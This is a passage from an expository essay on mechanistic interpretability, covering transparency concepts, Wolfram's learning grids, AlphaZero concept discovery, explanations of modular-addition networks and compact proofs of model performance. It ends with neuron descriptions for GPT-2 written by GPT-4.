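| Functional transparency (Creel) | The general recipe of weighted sums, but not the procedure that training found |
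| Structural transparency (Creel) | What each line of code does, but not how the weights together pick out dogs |
| Run transparency (Creel) | Everything about the operator's own run |

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts the multiplications at the implementation level, along with the hardware. Marr's definition suggests they belong one level up, at the algorithmic level, because they stay the same when a pencil replaces the chip. On either view, the operator lacks an account of what the numbers represent.

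Run transparency is useful for catching machine errors, which is part of why Creel values transparency. If the operator rounds the same way as the computer, makes no mistakes, and still gets a different answer, something went wrong in the machine. But the dog classifier mislabels dogs that are off the leash even when the machine runs without error.

Creel also points out that a machine-learning system has two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. The operator may know the first. Duede uses her scheme to argue that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network carries out, because that algorithm developed by itself during training. This can't be true of every network, since ARC worked out what its 10-weight network does, and other researchers have explained the steps of a somewhat larger one that does modular addition. Training is also not the only cause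 of functional opacity. Climate scientists write their own models, but over the years they add so many local fixes with no theoretical motivation that, in Creel's view, a model may no longer follow the algorithm it seems to have.

### Short code and long weights

Because of the gap between the two algorithms, Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers concentrate on how neural networks learn, and that neuroscientists do the same with brains. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students learn to understand those lines in a course. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, which nobody understood in the same way.

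Their argument depends on compressibility, which is how much shorter a description of a system can be than a list of all its parts and steps. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing the board game Go well. Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, assuming about 800 moves with 100 options for each, so a rule that eliminated half of them would hardly help. People have long written instruction books on Go, but any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal.

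Lillicrap and Kording expected networks that recognize everyday objects to be hard to compress as well, because many facts about the world don't follow from other facts. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that red ones appear in a famous song. Engineers had shrunk networks trained on a standard set of photographs, but not easily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the smaller networks either.

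This is a good reason not to expect a one-page description of everything a large network does, but a weaker reason to give up on particular questions. Even if the dog classifier contains a million incompressible facts about balloons and clowns, the leash could still be why it didn't label the terrier's photo a cat.

A short set of rules for a task also needn't describe the network that performs it. A network could learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe without using the three rules, just as the difference network gives the same four answers as the counting network without counting. ARC found this problem with its 432-weight network. Lillicrap and Kording had said that a really useful description would let people write a working network without training it. ARC built one by hand for its small task, but it explained little of the trained network.

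In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with the available methods would say they gave a good understanding of AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players, or of GPT-2. They allowed that such understanding might eventually be possible. Their assessment was fair at the time but is now out of date, because researchers have since explained some small networks in detail and parts of some large ones. Nobody has yet built a large language model by writing down its weights from an understanding of what they should do.

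### The learning process is opaque too

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that learning is hard to understand too, although the advice to study it instead assumes otherwise. They use "learning opacity" to mean people's lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, and they stress that it persists even for researchers who have the code, the data and every setting.

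A one-line formula from population biology shows how this can happen. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), and is then applied again to each result. If x starts at 0.51, the tenth result is about 0.530. If it starts at 0.52, the tenth result is about 0.996. An operator can do all ten steps in a few minutes and understand each one, but could hardly have guessed from the formula that changing the starting value by 0.01 would change the result so much.

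Stein and Raidl find three features in training that make its outcome similarly hard to foresee. The first is sensitivity to the starting weights, which researchers draw at random. In one experiment, the same network learned its task with one method of drawing them but not with another. The second is feedback. The adjustment to each weight depends on the current values of all the others, and then affects how they change. The third is sensitivity to the training data and its order. In one demonstration, researchers imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the retrained network changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

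The researchers designed the alteration in the last example to have this effect, and accidental changes of the same size would presumably do much less. Stein and Raidl also concede that switching to a different way of drawing the starting weights may not count as a small change.

They suspect that some of this opacity can't be removed, since a network that didn't respond to its data couldn't learn. That may be true of precise forecasts, but people who train networks, unlike people who study the weather, can go back to exactly the same start and change one thing. To test the story about leashes, they can retrain the dog classifier on photos of dogs without leashes and see whether the weight on S falls. There may be a very short explanation of why that weight is large, even if its exact value has no explanation shorter than the whole training run. For the largest models, even one such retraining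 would be extremely expensive.

So people understand the short training code in the sense that they know what it does at each step and can write useful variants of it, but they usually can't tell from the code what a particular network will end up doing.

### Wolfram's grids

Wolfram thinks there may often be no explanation of a network's weights beyond the calculation itself. He bases this on computational irreducibility, which may also be why nobody has made sense of his 307-step proof. Finding the thousandth step of an irreducible process takes roughly a thousand steps of work. An idealized pendulum is reducible, because a formula gives its position an hour from now, so nobody has to calculate the swings in between.

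In 2024 Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, looked for the simplest systems that can still learn. One kind is a grid of black and white cells that fills in row by row. Each cell's color depends on three cells in the row above, the one directly overhead and its two neighbors, according to one of two rules:

- Under the first rule, the cell is black only if the cell overhead is black and both of its neighbors are white.
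- Under the second rule, the cell is black if all three are black, or if exactly one is black and it isn't the one overhead.

The choice of rule at each position plays the part of the weights. In one task, the top row has a single black cell, and the black pattern below it has to survive for exactly 50 rows and then disappear. Wolfram's training method changes the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. This crude method worked. Different runs produced different grids. A few were simple, but most produced an intricate pattern that stopped at row 50 with no visible plan.

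A person can design a much simpler grid. If the first rule applies everywhere, the black cell copies itself straight down forever. Using the second rule at one position in that column, in the row where the pattern should end, turns that cell white. Its neighbors stay white under the first rule, so the pattern ends. Wolfram notes that one well-placed cell is enough, and that random changes normally don't produce this solution.

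He concluded that machine learning finds complicated computations that "happen" to do what the trainer wants, rather than building structured mechanisms. He says people can trace every step of these computations, but in general shouldn't expect a narrative that explains why they produce the result. He also doubts that machine learning would be nearly as successful if people insisted on systems they could understand.

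The grids are good evidence that training can miss an easy, understandable solution, but weaker evidence that no explanation exists. Wolfram expects the trained grids to be irreducible but does not prove it, and a complicated picture may have a simple description that nobody has noticed. The task of lasting 50 rows also has only one starting pattern, so nothing favors a method that would work on others. A photo classifier, by contrast, has to work on photos that weren't in its training data. But Wolfram also trained grids to compute logical functions correctly for every possible input, so the objection about a single starting pattern doesn't apply to them, and they looked messy too.

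The training method also matters. When Wolfram started from a uniform grid and always made the single change that helped most, he got what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to the lifetime task. This method is closer in spirit to how engineers train neural networks, but it got stuck on another task, learning a numerical function. Ordinary training also found a structured solution for ARC's smallest network, bringing it very close to the difference network.

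Wolfram allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of computational reducibility. Every irreducible system contains some, and they make it possible to state laws of nature. He is unsure whether those in a trained network will concern anything people care about, but one of his tools suggests that some will. For each position in a grid, he changed the rule there, ran the grid again, and recorded how the pattern's lifetime changed. The resulting map shows which changes would shorten or lengthen the pattern's life and which would have no effect. Knowing what would alter the output is part of what makes an explanation usable, though the map doesn't show why the grid works.

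Such maps take a lot of computation. A grid with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 positions, and testing each one requires filling in the whole grid again, so the full map takes about 100 million steps. The map also covers only one change at a time.

### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which handles new cases well must have picked up some structure in its data, and that this structure makes a short description possible. A network trained on random labels can memorize them but has nothing to generalize. They think that when a network does generalize, its internal steps already amount to an explanation of its behavior, which researchers have to extract.

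This gives them a way to tell a true explanation from a plausible story. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has what they call explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it also gives the right activations at each layer. Suppose someone explains the counting network by saying that the network compares its inputs. For the input (1, 1), this explanation correctly predicts an output of 0, but it also predicts that both hidden units will be at 0, when they are actually at 2 and 1. It is therefore behaviorally faithful on the four original cases but falls short on explanatory faithfulness.

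The stricter test isn't enough by itself, because a trace passes it perfectly. In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output. Every network has one for every input, and it is a formal proof that the network produces that output from the input. They class it as a purely implementation-level explanation, and usually a poor one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A good explanation also has to be short and use the features that the network learned. Shortness alone isn't enough, since, as they remark, compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand.

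Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study cells, organs or whole animals depending on what they want to find out, without asking which level is the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the ideal explanation is unique, though they agree that the most useful version depends on its purpose and on how precise it has to be. The 45,000 accounts produced in 2025 of a small exclusive-or network suggest that explanations can fit the activations and still disagree widely. For someone who wants to prevent a failure, that matters only if the accounts disagree about when it will happen.

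Ayonrinde and Jaburi's larger claim, the principle of explanatory optimism, is a conjecture. In its strong form, people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of the important behavior. The explanation must be fairly short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest this means that its length grows more slowly than the number of weights and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A stack of traces, one for each possible photo, would therefore not count. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which people could never grasp however good the explanation.

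They offer no proof and leave some of the terms for others to define. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well without representing anything real, which supports the idea that there is structure to find. But the dog classifier predicts well on photos of leashed dogs because it represents straps, which are real, so its success doesn't show that it has found what makes an animal a dog. A network's success also doesn't show that people could understand whatever it has found.

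Wolfram's pessimism and the weak form of this optimism could both be right, because a network could be irreducible as a whole and still have enough reducible pockets to cover most of the behavior people care about. No general argument so far shows how much those pockets cover, so researchers have to study each network to find out.

### Wet noses and queen moves

In *Bigger than a Blackbox* (2023), the computer scientist Robin Hill argues that the search for familiar concepts in a network's units starts from a mistake. Her example is a classifier that recognizes dogs. People are puzzled because its units don't seem to correspond to a wet nose, ears or fur, and she asks why they should. People may not recognize dogs that way themselves. They might go by the gait or the tilt of the head without knowing it. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and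 nobody would expect to find those in a network. Hill concludes that deep learning is a "number-crunching white box" rather than a black box, and that it looks mysterious only when people try to force its results into familiar concepts.

She is right that a network doesn't have to use human concepts, and that looking for a "wet nose" unit may be a waste of time. But the white box contains only what the operator has, and the operator can't foresee that the dog classifier will fail on dogs without leashes. Predicting such failures doesn't require a familiar concept. If S responded to a texture that no language has a word for, a person who had learned to spot the texture could predict the mistakes just as well.

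Familiar concepts also appear more often than Hill's argument would suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a network that was trained only to label images but developed units for fur and for car windows. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and was trained without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and the concepts of human players.

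The more direct test of Hill's objection is whether people can learn new concepts from a network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried this with four of the world's best chess players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with tree search. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play it preferred and some inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of numbers used to score the network's activations, that gave the preferred line the higher score at each step. For example, suppose three units have activations of 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line, and 2, 3 and 4 on an inferior one. The vector (0, 1, 0) counts only the second unit's activation, so it gives scores of 5 and 3. Many vectors might separate the lines, so the method favors those with small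 entries, most of them zero.

To decide where in the network to look, the researchers compared its activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games. In two of the late layers, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those for grandmasters' games. This suggested that those layers might hold something missing from human play.

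Each vector then had to pass two tests. To count as novel, it had to capture information in AlphaZero's games that human games lacked. To count as teachable, it had to represent a concept that another AI agent didn't have, and that agent had to improve faster at positions involving the concept after seeing examples of it. For each vector that passed, the researchers collected chess positions that illustrated its concept and used them as puzzles.

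In one of these, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as maneuvers that span the whole board, and warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

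The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the concepts and tried puzzles again. All four found AlphaZero's move more often the second time, and their comments showed some understanding of its plans.

Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. It had only four players, all of whom were taught, so we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. Even so, the result is a reasonable answer to Hill. The players got better at predicting the network's moves in positions where their habits would have misled them. They did this without needing the network to contain their own concepts, and without a satisfactory name for what they had learned.

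But they learned it from examples of good play, not from an account of the arithmetic. A grandmaster who now expects the queen to retreat still can't say how the weights produce that move. We also can't infer from the study how common alien concepts are in AlphaZero, because it selected for concepts that can be taught. A concept that no learner could pick up from examples would have failed the test with the other AI agent, and the grandmasters would never have seen it.

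## A small network whose steps were explained (2022 to 2025)

Researchers can explain much of how the weights of a small network that only adds two numbers produce its answer, whereas a grandmaster who has learned to expect AlphaZero's queen to retreat can't explain how that much larger network's weights produce the move. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of the small network, and other groups have since corrected and extended it.

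The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The network is a transformer, like GPT-2 and other language models, but it has only one layer and about 226,000 weights.

An operator who ran the network on 100 and 50 would first look up a row of 128 decimals for each number. The operator would then work through attention, in which a transformer mixes the numbers from different positions in its input, before calculating the activations of 512 hidden units and 113 scores, one for each possible answer. 37 gets the highest score. The calculation takes about 277,000 multiply-and-adds, or a little over three days at one a second, and none of it looks like carrying a digit or subtracting 113.

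After a few dozen pairs, the operator would probably notice that the network adds. But for a long stretch of its training, it would have been wrong to infer that the network could add every other pair. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and it soon got all of these right while still failing on most of the other 8,900 or so. An operator who tested it then, on training pairs alone, would have seen only correct answers and wrongly concluded that it could add the rest.

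### Adding on a clock

The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding these angles gives 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. This matches ordinary addition, since 7 + 8 = 15, which is 3 modulo 12.

The network has no operation for adding angles. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum by multiplication:

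cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 210° and 240°, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Those are the coordinates of 90°.

The last step gives each candidate answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the answer 3 scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbors 2 and 4 score cos 30° = 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

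With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are only about 3.2° apart. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, still scores 1, but 36 and 38 score 0.9985. The network only approximates these formulas, so an error of two parts in a thousand could give 36 or 38 the highest score.

Using several circles solves this problem. On a circle with frequency k, the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around k times, and the score of candidate c for inputs a and b is

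cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where 2π is a full turn. With k = 14, neighbors are about 45° apart and 38 scores only 0.71. This circle has near-ties too, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a whole number of turns. The near-ties are now 29 and 45, which are eight away from 37. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and added up the scores. Here is what happens for 100 + 50 if all five count equally (in the real network, some count more than others):

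| Frequencies | Score of 37 | Best wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 36 and 38, with 0.9985 |
| 14 | 1 | 29 and 45, with 0.9985 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 21 and 53, with 2.59 |

The five circles increase the lead of the right answer from 0.0015 to 2.41. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks using a single frequency exist, but training rarely produces them because their leads are so small. McCracken and colleagues also showed that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

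### Does the network really do this?

The network could get the same sums in some other way, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the procedure in its weights. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 different frequencies. An arbitrary list usually needs all 56. In the network's table of decimals for the inputs, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later steps used five of those.

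The hidden units showed the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. When the researchers replaced those 433 activations with the values from the formulas, accuracy did not change, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by only 3%.

They then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores sharply increased the loss, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70%. They also removed the ten quantities that the last step is supposed to use from the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers an equal chance.

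These tests are much stronger evidence than a match between the formula and the answers, because they change the parts that the explanation names. They also show that the explanation is not exact. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the scores. The procedure leaves out the other 5%, and the network does slightly better without it.

Someone who knows the procedure can make predictions that they couldn't make from knowing only that the network adds. For example, if an engineer removes every frequency except 14, the most likely wrong answers should be off by eight, rather than by one as a person would expect from a slip in arithmetic.

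### The sudden improvement during training

Around the 10,000th pass through the training data, the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped from low to nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after going on vacation and forgetting to stop a training run.

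Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to look behind the jump. One of their measures, restricted loss, is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its scores. The other, excluded loss, is its error on the training pairs when those five are missing. A memorized table of answers should barely depend on five particular frequencies, so removing them should hurt only if the network relies on the circles. The two measures divide training into three periods:

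| Passes through the training data | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorized the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually came to rely on the circles, though its error on new pairs hardly changed |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded and the error on new pairs suddenly fell |

The circles had therefore formed well before the jump. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks all the weights, seems to drive the change. The circles can produce the right answers with smaller weights than the memorized table, so weight decay favors them. With less weight decay the network took much longer to improve, and without weight decay or a similar rule it never improved. Beckmann and Queloz note that grokking usually makes a network more compressible.

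This is a good explanation of the jump after the fact but a poor way to predict it, because both measures require the five frequencies, which the researchers knew only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

Another training run would produce other frequencies. In February 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained what determines the frequencies in a simpler network without attention. Each hidden unit starts with random weights, which amount to a weak mixture of all frequencies. During training, a frequency grows much faster than the others if it starts out large and its waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights happen to be nearly in step. That frequency ends up dominating the unit. He, Wang and colleagues compare this process to a lottery in which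 the starting weights are the tickets, and they proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the network.

Researchers can explain in fair detail why this network has these frequencies and not others, but they are still working on why training produces waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that an analysis that starts by breaking the weights down into waves assumes part of the answer, and tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

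### The pizza procedure

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer like Nanda's. In another, they fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally. Both networks put the numbers on circles and got every sum right. But in the second, the score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, which is inconsistent with the clock formula.

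Zhong and colleagues called its procedure the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, 45°. Both pairs sum to 3 on the clock, and the midpoints of all pairs that sum to 3 lie on one line through the center. Doubling either angle gives the position of 3, because 450° is the same position as 90°. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, which gives the procedure its name.

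The procedure has a blind spot. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the clock. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, and nothing about the center reveals which answer is right. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite give only a weak signal. The score becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

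The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks toward 0 as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues cut the second network down to one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, the network got 33% of sums right and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it got 91% right, because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When the standard transformer was cut down in the same way, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between its inputs in this way.

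Both networks always give the right answer when intact, so anyone who uses them that way can ignore how they work. The procedure matters to someone who wants to shrink a network or run it on noisy hardware. Someone who knows that the network uses the pizza procedure can say which sums are likely to fail first, much as someone who knows that a network counts can predict how a faulty sensor will affect it.

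Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the clock, those with wider layers tended to use the pizza, and some seemed to use both. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers on circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Another network that adds may therefore use neither the clock nor the pizza.

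Zhong and colleagues had shown that the hidden units double the midpoint's angle, but only by running every input and looking at the results, which left unexplained how the units do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked this out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each unit responds most strongly to a certain direction and adds to the scores a wave shifted by twice that direction's angle. Adding up these waves is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each unit. Calculus gives the exact area, which is the wave for the doubled angle.

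Yip and colleagues also explained why, in one network, the clock formula fitted the complete scores better than the pizza formula did (98% of the variation against 86%). Most units also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This extra signal helps the right answer most when the inputs are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weak. The pizza formula alone would therefore make the intact network seem weaker on such inputs than it is.

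### One account of both

In 2025, two papers by overlapping groups argued that the clock and the pizza differ less than they seem. McCracken and colleagues compared both with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose the unknown number is a whole number from 0 to 90. If dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, there are 13 candidates, starting with 3, 10 and 17. If dividing it by 13 leaves a remainder of 10, there are seven, starting with 10, 23 and 36. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders together identify the number.

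This doesn't work directly for 59 or 113, which are prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version. Each frequency favors a group of candidate answers that are close together on its circle. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 favors 29, 37 and 45, and the other frequencies rule out 29 and 45, leaving 37. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of doing the same thing. The description also fitted networks with several layers, which earlier accounts had not covered.

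That explanation is more general but less detailed. Someone who knows only that a network narrows down candidates in this way can't tell that a pruned pizza network will fail on inputs that are far apart.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, questioned whether the networks use two different procedures. The numbers that reach the hidden units should trace a circle if attention adds the angles, as Zhong and colleagues had described for the clock, and fill a disc if it averages the points. Moisescu-Pareja's group trained hundreds of networks and also examined the clock network that Zhong's group had published, which had a disc nearly identical to the pizza network's. They concluded that the clock in Zhong's sense "does not occur naturally in practice".

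Their result applies to networks that put the numbers on circles and meet some further conditions. If it holds up, it changes the explanation of how the middle of the network combines two angles into one. Nanda's tests of the frequencies and the final scores do not depend on how that happens, so predictions based on them about the effect of removing a frequency would still be right. But researchers were still disagreeing about one of the algorithm's main steps almost three years after a paper described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered.

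The simpler network of He and colleagues, which adds modulo 23, has perhaps the most complete explanation so far. Each hidden unit contributes a noisy estimate of the answer, and the errors mostly cancel when the estimates are combined. But in an idealized version of the network, two wrong answers still have raised scores, at twice each input. For 3 + 8, the scores of 6 and 16 rise about half as far above the rest as the score of 11 does. If a slightly damaged network of this kind gets a sum wrong, a good first guess is that its answer will be twice one of the inputs.

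The explanation also accounts for an odd experimental result. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, the size of x without its sign. The x terms cancel across the hidden units, so only the |x| terms matter. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with |x| after training, the network still got every sum right. When they replaced it with x³, which, unlike |x|, depends on the sign of x, accuracy fell to 4%, about the level of chance.

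The approach has since spread to multiplication, where an earlier study had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looked at the numbers in a different order, as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 and then repeat. So 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, and their product is 3⁷, which equals 3. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which can be done on a clock. The pattern was already in the weights, but people had to know this order to find it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also points to a general circuit for addition in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

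### Putting a number on understanding

A person could be certain that Nanda's network adds correctly by running all 12,769 pairs, which would take more than a century by hand but require no understanding of the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring an explanation by how much of this work it saves. They wanted to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. One way is to try every input and count the correct answers. The other is to show from the weights that the network must be right on whole groups of inputs, which requires knowing something true about how it works.

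The researchers tested this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks had attention but no hidden units, and were right 99.92% of the time on average. Their attention gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the network copies the number with the most weight.

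Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this knowledge. A computer carried out the calculations for each network. These three give an idea of the range (the times assume one operation a second):

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Time by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 141 trillion | 4.5 million years |
| Check only simplified inputs | 95.31% | about 34 million | 13 months |
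| Also use the way attention depends on size | 70.2% | about 2 million | 24 days |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a kind of average. For example, the network must be right on the input 50, 20, 30, 40 if it is right on 50, 20, 20, 40 and on 50, 30, 30, 40, and on a few similar inputs made from the same numbers. So the proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The third proof also uses the fact that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. It can then treat many small numbers as a group and assume the worst case for each group.

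The figure of 70.2% is a lower bound on accuracy, and the networks are right far more often than that. Anything the proof doesn't explain has to be counted as reducing accuracy as much as possible. The missing 30 percentage points are roughly how much this lowers the bound.

Most of that difficulty comes from errors that are tiny in practice. In the calculation of attention, the pattern of giving more weight to larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The calculation multiplies several tables of weights together. If a proof simplifies each table separately, it has to allow for the small errors all lining up, and that worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. In the real networks the errors don't line up, but the researchers know this only because they multiplied out the tables. Gross and colleagues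 call such errors "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they stay small.

If they are right, a short and correct explanation of what a network does can still leave a remainder that people can only check by calculation. Gross and colleagues suggested that it may be better to ask how large the errors typically are than how large they could be. ARC, which funded their project, takes a similar approach when it estimates the accuracy of the networks in *AlgZoo*.

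Some evidence suggests that the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee do reflect understanding. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks in which the simple pattern of attention was purer. The relationship was moderate, accounting for 41% of the variation for the type of proof where it was clearest.

A weak guarantee can also reflect a gap in the mathematics. Yip and colleagues applied the method to the hidden units of a pizza network. Their rectangles were off by 3% to 5% of the exact area, but without trying every input, they could prove only that the error is at most 48% to 70%. They blamed this partly on not fully understanding how errors from neighboring rectangles cancel, which is a problem in estimating areas that doesn't depend on neural networks.

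The method has shown that some explanations were incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it on networks that had learned to combine operations such as reorderings of a list. Earlier explanations of these networks had missed much of their structure. A fuller explanation led to good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those for which the proof failed worked in some other way. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

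So far, the method has worked only on small networks with a precisely defined task. A proof of accuracy needs a definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most questions people ask a language model. People have also had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck for larger models and tries to get around it with a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the first network's activations into features a proof could use.

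## Partial explanations of large language models (2023 to 2026)

Nobody has yet explained a whole large language model, by compact proofs or any other means. Since 2023, researchers have instead explained pieces of language models, such as what makes one hidden unit respond or how a model gets one sum right. They have also had to work out how to tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good.

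### Scoring a description by what a reader can predict

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reversed Lipton's test of simulatability. They asked whether a reader could predict the activations of a hidden unit, usually called a neuron, from a description in words alone, without stepping through any calculations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

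People could not have written and tested that many descriptions, so OpenAI's GPT-4 model did both jobs:

1. GPT-4 gets some passages of text along with the neuron's activation for each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and a passage, and guesses the neuron's activation for each token.
3. The researchers compare the guesses with the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the description was no help.

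Suppose a neuron's activations for the words "The cat chased a mouse" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4. A reader given the description "cats" might guess 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between those guesses and the real activations is 0.875. A reader given the description "animals" might guess 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which raises the correlation to 0.92.

An operator running GPT-2 XL by hand has all the numbers and gets every activation right without a description. The reader has to predict the activations from the description, without seeing the weights, and does well only if the description is good, so the score measures part of what makes an explanation usable.

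OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that "the vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Only just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Scores rose when the researchers had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions. They also rose for models trained with a different activation function, so part of the difficulty came from the network being described rather than from GPT-4's writing.

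A description can score highly and still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the same descriptions through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron activates on all the text that fits its description and no other text. The second checked whether changing the neuron affects how the model handles the concept described. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the paper found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

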